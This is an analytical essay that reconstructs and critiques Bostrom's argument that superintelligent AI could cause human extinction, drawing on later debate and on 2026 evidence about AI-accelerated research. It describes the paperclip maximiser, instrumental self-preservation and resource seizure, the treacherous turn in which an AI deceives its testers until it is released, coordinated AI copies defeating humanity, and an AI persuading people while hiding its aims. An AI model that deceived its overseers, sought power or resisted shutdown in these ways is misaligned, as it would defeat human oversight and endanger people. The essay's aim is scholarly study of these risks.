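# The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction, premise by premise

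## Bostrom's argument for extinction, step by step

In most discussions, the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction rests on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014 in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes the book as having roughly three parts: how people might build machines far more intelligent than themselves, why the default result would probably be catastrophic, and what people could do about it. The argument for extinction takes up less than two pages at the start of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?". Bostrom reasons that the first superintelligent machine might be in a position to decide the future, that its goals could easily be ones no human has, and that it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit. People are made of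 usable matter and need much more of it to stay alive, so he concludes on page 116 that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

The machine in this argument is not angry and need not be conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about catastrophic AI risk in general. The danger depends on what a system can do, what people allow it to do and which safeguards surround it. The familiar story of a machine that turns on its makers adds unnecessary assumptions.

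Bostrom built the argument on earlier work. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives", such as self-preservation, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote the argument's best-known line, that the AI neither hates nor loves people but can use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

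In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) then stated two theses that the book adopts. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. The book added an argument that a single machine might end up with power over everyone.

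### The terms and the paperclip maximiser

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, because it cannot also run a laboratory, plan a campaign or persuade a bank to make a loan. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to let its holder override all opposition. If the holder uses that lead to take charge, the result is a singleton, which is a world order with one effective decision-maker at the highest level. The term is neutral, since a world government would also be a singleton, and Bostrom allows for one that enforces a few treaties and otherwise leaves everybody alone. In an interview with Noema, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he contrasts a single unrivalled AI with a "multipolar"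 outcome, in which many systems of comparable ability compete.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) traces to Bostrom's writing of 2003. This is a superintelligence whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Wire, electricity and factories are instrumental goals for it, and so is its own continued operation, since it can't make paperclips if it is switched off. The example is deliberately silly, and Bostrom also uses others, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. These are all non-anthropomorphic goals, meaning final goals unlike those people have.

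Two descriptions of such a machine, "misaligned" and "indifferent", are easily confused. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions from the literature, some about a system's goals and others about its behaviour. He observes that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would already count as misaligned; such a fault would kill nobody. An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, for or against, to whether people live. The paperclip maximiser is both misaligned and indifferent, and its indifference makes it lethal. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* offers an animal parallel in the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction although nobody had set out to exterminate it.

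### The six steps

With those terms in hand, the argument on pages 115 and 116 runs as follows.

1. The power premise: the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, form a singleton and shape the future of Earth-originating life.
2. The goal premise: its final goals could easily be non-anthropomorphic.
3. The acquisition premise: it would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit.
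4. The interim conclusion: the first superintelligence may therefore have the power to remake the world, a goal that has nothing to do with people, and a reason to take whatever it can reach.
5. The dependence premise: people consist of usable resources and depend on many more to survive.
6. The conclusion: humanity could easily, and quickly, become extinct.

The paperclip maximiser illustrates these premises. A manufacturer builds it, and it becomes so capable that no government or rival can stop it. Its goal is to make paperclips, and nothing in that goal concerns people. With more metal, energy and land it can make more paperclips, and no number is ever enough. People starve because it builds factories on the land where their food was grown.

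Bostrom supports the power premise in earlier chapters, where he argues that one project might pull far ahead of all the others. For the goal premise, he starts from the orthogonality thesis, which establishes only that a very intelligent machine *can* have a strange goal. To argue that it "could easily" have one, he adds that a goal like calculating pi is much simpler to build in than a concern for human welfare. He had grown more confident of this by the time of the book, where he calls the pi machine "in fact technically a lot easier" to build, than in the 2012 paper, where he calls it "probably technically easier". He also attaches the condition "absent a special effort", so the goal premise describes a world in which developers either do not try hard to give the machine good goals or try and fail.

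Bostrom's argument needs the goal premise as well as the acquisition premise because, although almost every final goal would lead a machine to seize resources, some would not. People already use much of the Earth's land for things they care about, such as growing food and housing themselves. A machine that cared about the same things would have no reason to seize those resources, because they would already be used as it wanted. The goal premise is meant to show that nobody can count on a machine having a goal of this kind.

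### Two reconstructions

Bostrom did not number his steps, and the people who have numbered them disagree about how much he claimed. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), finds three premises: the first superintelligence *could* obtain a decisive strategic advantage; there is no necessary relationship between intelligence and benevolence; and a superintelligence is likely to converge on instrumental goals that are hostile to human interests. Danaher mentions human bodies and the resources people rely on as examples of what the machine might acquire, so he treats the dependence premise as an illustration of the acquisition premise. For the conclusion, he quotes page 116, including the qualifiers "may" and "could easily".

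Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the book's argument in Argdown, a notation for recording which claims support which. His premises are stronger at nearly every point. In his version, the superintelligence *has* the means to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. *All* superintelligent systems, whatever their final goals, are likely to want as many physical resources as possible, whereas Bostrom wrote of "an extremely wide range" of goals. The machine is also *likely* to take control of everything and so end human civilisation "as we know it". Betz has no separate dependence premise because he already counts people among the resources. Unlike Danaher, he includes the premise that the creation of a superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility.

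Danaher follows the wording of page 116 more closely than Betz does. But Betz's reading has some basis, because a page earlier Bostrom calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, which sounds like more than a bare possibility. Betz's extra premise is also useful, because the six steps begin with the first superintelligence already in existence and don't address whether or when anybody builds one. The more serious difference is between the two versions' conclusions. Civilisation as we know it could disappear without humans going extinct, for example if millions of subsistence farmers survived.

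### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that every human being is dead. The paperclip maximiser causes it if the factories spread until the last person has starved.

Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not people survive. If the maximiser set aside one well-stocked island for humans and used the rest of the planet, people might live there in comfort for a million years but never again decide anything important. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for permanent disempowerment combined with survival and even material prosperity.

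Existential catastrophe is the widest of the three terms. It covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A dictatorship that used obedient AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would be an example, even though humanity would survive and a human would be in charge. Bostrom opens chapter 8 with existential catastrophe and closes the argument with extinction. He mentions the further risk that humanity might survive in some "highly suboptimal state" only in an endnote.

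Of these outcomes, only extinction needs the dependence premise. If people were made of something no machine could use and needed no resources to live, the paperclip maximiser would still gain the upper hand and take the rest of the reachable universe. Everyone would be alive, but humanity would have lost control of its future, along with nearly everything it might have become. So the first four steps are enough for disempowerment and, on most views of what humanity's potential is worth, for existential catastrophe. Thorstad examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that goes from powerful misaligned systems to the disempowerment of humanity and counts that as the catastrophe, with no premise about the atoms people are made of or the food they need.

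Just before he sums up, Bostrom mentions a second motive. People might be threats to the machine, and it could kill them for that reason even if they were useless as material. He drops this from the summary, and it fits a little awkwardly with the power premise, since a machine that can override all opposition has little to fear, though people who might build a second superintelligence would remain a danger to it. The step to extinction therefore depends on the dependence premise, which has to establish more than Bostrom's single sentence suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs an argument of its own, because people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances and some of them may adapt to almost anything. For extinction to follow, the machine has to take so much of the resources people depend on, in so many places, that nobody anywhere can survive.

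### "Could" and "would"

Bostrom words his summary cautiously. He writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have alien goals and "would likely" have reason to acquire resources, and that extinction "could easily" follow.

Two claims about what could happen may both be true even if the two things could not happen together. Suppose that only a large, careful project that had spent years working on its machine's goals could get far enough ahead of the others to take control. The first superintelligence could then gain the power to shape the future, because a careful project might build it, and it could have a goal like maximising paperclips, because a careless project might build it instead. But no machine would have both that power and such a goal.

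Even if each premise is probable, there may be no future in which all three hold. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, and the power premise fails in futures 1 to 4, the goal premise in futures 5 to 8, and the acquisition premise in futures 9, 10, 1 and 2. Each premise is then more likely than not, since it holds in six of the ten futures, but all three never hold together.

Bostrom argues that a machine with no serious rivals would acquire resources without limit, and he warns that competitors of similar power might change its calculations. In chapter 8 he applies this argument to a machine whose final goal is something like calculating pi or making paperclips. His premise about acquisition therefore already includes the other two, about power and goals. The link between power and goals is weaker, because the argument requires that a single machine could easily have both, and he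 argues for each separately. Even if a single machine could easily have both, the argument doesn't settle how probable extinction is. Someone who takes "could easily" to mean one chance in twenty has a very good reason to work on preventing extinction, and should still expect to survive.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws an appropriately modest conclusion from the two theses. If agents with most possible final goals do tend to seek power, nobody should be *extremely* confident, before deploying a capable AI, that it will not seek power.

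Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a sentence that Lawfare quotes, they apply the title to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods. To reach that claim from Bostrom's argument, one has to strengthen each premise, so that the machine *will* gain the power, *will* have goals that leave people out and *will* take what people need to live. A single superintelligence built by such methods that left people alive would refute Yudkowsky and Soares but not Bostrom, who concludes only that extinction could happen.

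Their claim is still conditional. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses a related hypothesis, roughly that optimising arbitrarily hard for a goal would end in human extinction, and notes that someone can accept it without predicting that extinction will happen. The hypothesis also leaves open how much optimisation it would take.

### The steps Bostrom leaves unstated

Bostrom admits on page 116 that there are "some loose ends in this reasoning". One way to find them is to look for ways people might survive even if the numbered premises are true. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) does something similar with a shorter argument, whose two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. The paper classifies "survival stories", the ways things could go well for people because one of these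 premises is false. Bostrom's argument needs four assumptions beyond its numbered premises.

Bostrom also has to assume that the AI's goals give no weight to people. The goal premise does not guarantee this, since a machine could have a bizarre final goal and still have some concern for human life. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that for a catastrophe, the AI has to be misaligned in a much stronger sense than in the green-tea case. It might put far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people. Or it might give that harm a decent weight but value something else so much that it outweighs the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping".

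The paperclip maximiser can illustrate swamping. If it values each human life as highly as a million paperclips, eight billion people are worth eight quadrillion paperclips, or eight billion tonnes of metal at a gram apiece. The Earth weighs several hundred billion times as much. A machine that had to choose between the people and the planet's material would therefore choose the material, even though the value it places on each person sounds generous. The example doesn't show that the machine would ever have to make that choice, and the argument depends heavily on whether it would.

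Bostrom's argument also requires that an AI gain more by taking people's resources than by cooperating with them. He made this explicit in 2012, writing that a machine that calculates pi might for a time do best by cooperating with people, but that its behaviour would turn sinister once it expected more decimals from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate. The summary on page 116 of the book omits this comparison, so a reader could easily conclude that having a use for people's resources is reason enough for an AI to take them.

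The argument also assumes that no other party protects people. This follows if the machine forms a singleton, because nobody else would be strong enough to intervene. But the power premise is only that the machine may form one. In a multipolar world, a government with its own AI systems, or another AI with friendlier goals, might defend people or just get in the paperclip maximiser's way.

The last premise is that nobody stops the AI before it is too strong. Bostrom grants that it might seem incredible for a project to release such a machine without good reason to trust it, or for the rest of society to allow it. His main reply is what he calls the treacherous turn. A sufficiently intelligent machine with hostile goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because good behaviour gets it released. Its developers test it, find nothing wrong and release it. It acts on its real goals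 only when people can no longer stop it.

Danaher thinks this reply proves too much. If good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, then no amount of testing could reassure anyone, and for all we know some existing system is already hiding bad goals. He compares the position to David Hume's doubt that past sunrises give any reason to expect another. He also complains of "an absurdly low modal standard" in the debate, meaning that people give scenarios great weight merely because they are possible. But he acknowledges that someone who accepts Bostrom's treacherous turn could draw the opposite conclusion, that people should be far more worried than even Bostrom is and should shut down AI research altogether.

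The comparison with Hume seems overdrawn. Suppose that before any tests a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system is safe, a 40 per cent chance that it is unsafe in ways that tests would reveal, and a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe and able to hide the fact. If the system passes, the 40 per cent is eliminated and the chance that it is safe rises to 50 out of 60, or about 83 per cent, so the tests were worth doing. But a hundred more tests of the same kind will leave the figure at 83 per cent, because a system that can hide its goals passes those too. Only a different kind of evidence could raise it, such as an inspection of the machine's inner workings, and Bostrom suspects that a clever enough machine could disguise those as well. How worried to be then depends on the initial estimate of 10 per cent. Danaher's complaint still has force here, because the bare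 possibility of a deceptive machine does not establish whether that estimate should be 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 60 per cent.

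## Whether an AI could gain the power to decide humanity's future

Bostrom's premise about power is that the first superintelligence may be able to shape the future of Earth-originating life. That power leads to extinction only if three conditions hold: the AI is far more capable than people; its advantage is large enough to override human opposition, including from whoever controls its electricity; and an industrial base exists that runs without human labour.

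Even a superintelligent AI would need this industrial base. It would run on chips, which wear out, and people make the new ones, run the power stations, repair the transmission lines and mine the copper. If everybody died tomorrow, the data centres would stop soon afterwards. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips for a million years would therefore need people until machines did all of this work. It could still take control much earlier and keep people alive to work, in which case humanity would lose control of its future well before it was in danger of dying out.

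### The intelligence explosion

The usual reason for expecting an AI far more capable than people is Good's intelligence explosion. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into a chain of premises. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, includes this chain. The premises are that people will build AI of roughly human level, that AI surpassing most humans, which Chalmers calls AI+, will follow soon afterwards, and that AI far beyond the human level, which he calls AI++, will follow soon after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", so a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could break the chain.

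The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This increase in design capacity would keep Good's series of ever better machines going.

Bostrom describes the speed of the process with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

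Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do most of the research, optimisation power grows only as fast as companies can hire and spend. Bostrom's "crossover" is the moment when AI systems begin to supply most of the effort. From then on, every gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

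The pace of progress after crossover depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability keeps doubling at equal intervals. If it rises in proportion to capability, the two cancel out and capability grows linearly. If it rises faster than that, progress slows even though the machines doing the research keep getting better. AI that improves AI therefore does not necessarily produce an explosion. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years, which looks like an explosion. But ten doublings take a decade if each takes a year, and about 26 years if each takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

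Thorstad is one of the main critics of the singularity hypothesis, the claim that such a burst of improvement will happen. As Bales and colleagues report, he argues on empirical grounds that the rapid growth of recent decades will level off. He also argues that Chalmers gives too little reason to believe the proportionality thesis, and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are either unconvincing or don't support an explosion. One of those reasons is that developers who can't find better algorithms can add hardware instead. That may well be true, but someone has to make the hardware, and a chip factory takes years to build.

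Bales and colleagues also question whether intelligence can be measured in the way a proportionality thesis requires, using quantities that can be multiplied. If levels of intelligence can only be ranked, one system may be more intelligent than another but never twice as intelligent, and nobody can state the thesis. Chalmers shows that the argument can also be made about narrower capabilities, such as skill at designing and training AI systems, but the same doubt applies to those.

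On balance, Bales and colleagues find the thesis less outlandish than it first appears. It only has to hold for enough improvements to reach AI++, and each improvement could take years of trial and error. But if improvements took years, progress would be too slow to carry one project far ahead of all the others.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

Until recently, this dispute was about hypothetical machines. By the end of 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of the work of improving AI, and the dispute could draw on measurements.

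In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

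A sharp bend like this could be the early part of an intelligence explosion or a company catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the company's model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve bends sharply once, while the company applies its backlog, and then settles down.

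Loss also measures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, the pieces of text they generate. If METR is right, a model can become much better at predicting the next piece of text without improving as much at long tasks.

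More direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted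 most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

This acceleration also has a rival explanation in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present), observes that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced such training, while progress in Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents weren't yet good enough, so the later one may just be the same kind of training taking effect at Anthropic.

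Even if AI assistance caused most of the doubling in speed, that is not yet an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour. More labour produces more effective research, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. More effective research produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's results show that better AI supplies far more labour than he had believed, but only slightly strengthen the case for the other two links. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without such growth. But a shortage of compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, which would be very fast but no longer accelerating. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

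Another objection is that some algorithmic improvements pay off only in very large training runs, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers might never benefit from them. Davidson accepts this objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), but he expects the effect to be small because of how he thinks companies measure their progress.

The forecasts reflect this uncertainty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed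 that the gap between their probabilities was not huge. It also matters less for the power premise than it seems to, because both probabilities are far too high to dismiss an explosion before 2029 but leave plenty of room for it not to happen by then.

### How a lead becomes a decisive advantage

Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by about 40 per cent. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. A sufficiently fast explosion could therefore turn a modest lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

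The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether this would happen in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very rapidly. Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools can each be used to improve the others. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

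Hanson's real-life test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It seemed an ideal start for an UberTool, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled through time to see a demonstration of modern software.

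Hanson also lists conditions that affect how far a winner can get ahead of its competitors. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins make further wins easier, and smaller when competitors share standards, buy from one another or learn each other's secrets. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information leaked more easily in the later cases, and expects leaks to limit future winners as well.

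Yudkowsky accepts the list and adds "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thinks recursivity and cumulative advantage together explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better text editor helped Engelbart's engineers write but left the brains that did the inventing unchanged, whereas an AI that improves its own ability to do research becomes a better inventor.

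That difference is real, and Anthropic's results make it less hypothetical than it was in 2008. But it doesn't refute Hanson's point about leaks. If capability doubles every month and stolen secrets cut the leader's six-month lead to one month, its advantage shrinks from a factor of 64 to a factor of 2. Recent history also favours Hanson so far. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 put it ahead for a while, and then Anthropic caught up. When OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published its own in reply.

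Some who expect an explosion worry about leaks for a different reason. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that the companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal the superintelligence during the explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down if they saw the explosion going wrong.

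Even a large technical lead might fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses whether a superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues reply that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence in any particular defence, but it gives no reason to think that every defence would fail, since greater intelligence doesn't make every physical task possible.

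### Whether the argument needs a single AI

Holden Karnofsky's argument does not depend on a sudden lead. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely at a computer, and asks how many of them there would be.

Training a human-level AI takes far more computing power than running it. If training requires as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, the machines that trained it can run 300 million copies for a year. Using a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies could run if human-level AI arrives around 2036. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently,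 so their number might soon reach billions. People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects that many copies to find human allies and hardware that their opponents cannot reach.

Karnofsky wants to know whether the AIs would defeat humanity if they tried, so he assumes that they coordinate against it. His argument is therefore only as strong as that assumption. The world already contains several hundred million highly skilled people, and they pose no threat to everyone else because they have no common purpose. A common purpose is easier to imagine among copies of a single model, which all come from the same training, than among systems that rival companies and governments have trained for different ends. Karnofsky rejects the objection that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, because he thinks what matters is the total strength of AIs against that of humans,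 but this is true only if the AIs take the same side.

AIs might also gain power without fighting for it. Bales and colleagues point out that people may give AIs power because capable systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Sienicki and Sienicki add that systems well short of superhuman ability can become hard to control if enough of them are connected to important decisions. Neither route requires an intelligence explosion or a single dominant machine, so humanity could lose control even if the power premise is false as Bostrom words it.

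Several powerful AIs could make people safer if one protected them from the rest, or put them in more danger if the AIs fought each other. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He puts the chance that such a takeover would kill billions of people at roughly 50 per cent.

An AI that already rules the world loses almost nothing by expanding its industry a little more slowly to keep the planet habitable, but an AI at war with an equal may lose everything by doing so. A few days' delay hardly changes the total resources available to the AIs, but it can decide which of them gets the larger share. Each therefore has a strong reason to build as fast as it can and to take whatever people are using. Christiano also thinks weaker AIs might kill many people during the takeover itself, to carry out threats or to eliminate the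 danger people pose.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would cut such a fight short. So the pace of the intelligence explosion affects how extinction would happen as well as how likely it is. The faster the explosion, the more likely a takeover by Bostrom's lone machine becomes, and the less likely a war between AIs with people caught in it.

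### Whether an AI could do without people

Gaining power over people is different from killing all of them. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to refute it by examining whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try.

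The team found that causing human extinction would be very hard but could not rule it out. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team still judged that engineered pandemics and deliberate, extreme heating of the climate could in principle kill everyone, but that an AI would have to overcome immense obstacles and could not do it by accident.

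According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The study is a limited test of Bostrom's argument because extinction is not the paperclip maximiser's objective. The team examined weapons, disease and climate change, but not an industrial economy that expands until no farmland remains. The finding that extinction could not happen by accident therefore does not extend to Bostrom's case, though the point about dispersal still applies.

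Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI would not need to hurry. It argues that people who had lost control would probably not regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to finish whatever it had begun. Remote islands and mountain valleys, which protect people well against a sudden catastrophe, would protect them much less well against a permanent ruler of the planet. But this reply works only if the AI's control is secure, so it assumes the advantage over human opposition that the power premise is meant to establish.

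RAND's requirement that an AI keep operating without human support corresponds to the need for an industrial base. The study covers a fairly short period, in which society collapses and the AI must still act to reach the last survivors. But an AI with a lasting goal would need to replace human labour indefinitely, with machines that can mine ore, maintain a power grid, make chips and build more machines.

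People might well do most of the work of replacing human workers themselves, because automation is profitable. An AI already in control could also direct them to do it. Dependence on human workers therefore delays extinction more than it prevents it, and the length of the delay depends partly on how quickly robots improve. Erdil forecasts that in 2027 AIs will be able to control robots that perform simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Repairing a chip factory would require far more capable robots. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who stress that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

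A superintelligence would presumably speed up robotics, so nobody can infer from today's robots how long industry would still need human workers. But if software reaches superintelligence years before industry can run by itself, there will be a period in which an AI could rule people but would still need them to survive.

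## Whether a very intelligent system can have any goal

Bostrom's argument depends on the possibility of a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goal, even though the goal is worthless. He defends this possibility with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In 2012 he described the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The thesis is his answer to a common first reaction, that anything clever enough to outwit humanity would also recognize that paperclips are not worth a single human life.

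By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A search for the best plan needs a goal to score plans by, but the same search works whatever the goal is. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks what people would do if aliens credibly offered them a million dollars for every paperclip. They would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions and could answer them just as well.

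Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, but not a goal like making paperclips.

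An objector might still say that intelligence brings true beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs change what an agent wants. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine with no desire to avoid doing wrong could learn that killing is wrong and carry on killing. Hume's view supports Bostrom's claim, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. A machine might even pursue a goal effectively without anything like human beliefs and desires.

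Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and Bostrom's argument requires only that an excellent planner can have a terrible goal.

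### Possible, buildable and likely

People often confuse three claims about a superintelligence with a worthless goal: that it is possible, that people could build one, and that they are likely to. Bostrom's wording covers only the first. Certain theoretical designs support that claim directly because they pursue whatever goal they are given, although they need impractically large amounts of computing power.

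Armstrong extends the thesis to machines people could build. He argues that if this were false, and every superintelligence people could build ended up with decent goals, a ruthless government that wanted a ruthless machine would fail to build one, even if it knew about the obstacle and did everything it could to get around it. That is hard to believe, but as Armstrong recognises, the argument is weaker against the more modest view that only a few particular goals are impossible for such machines.

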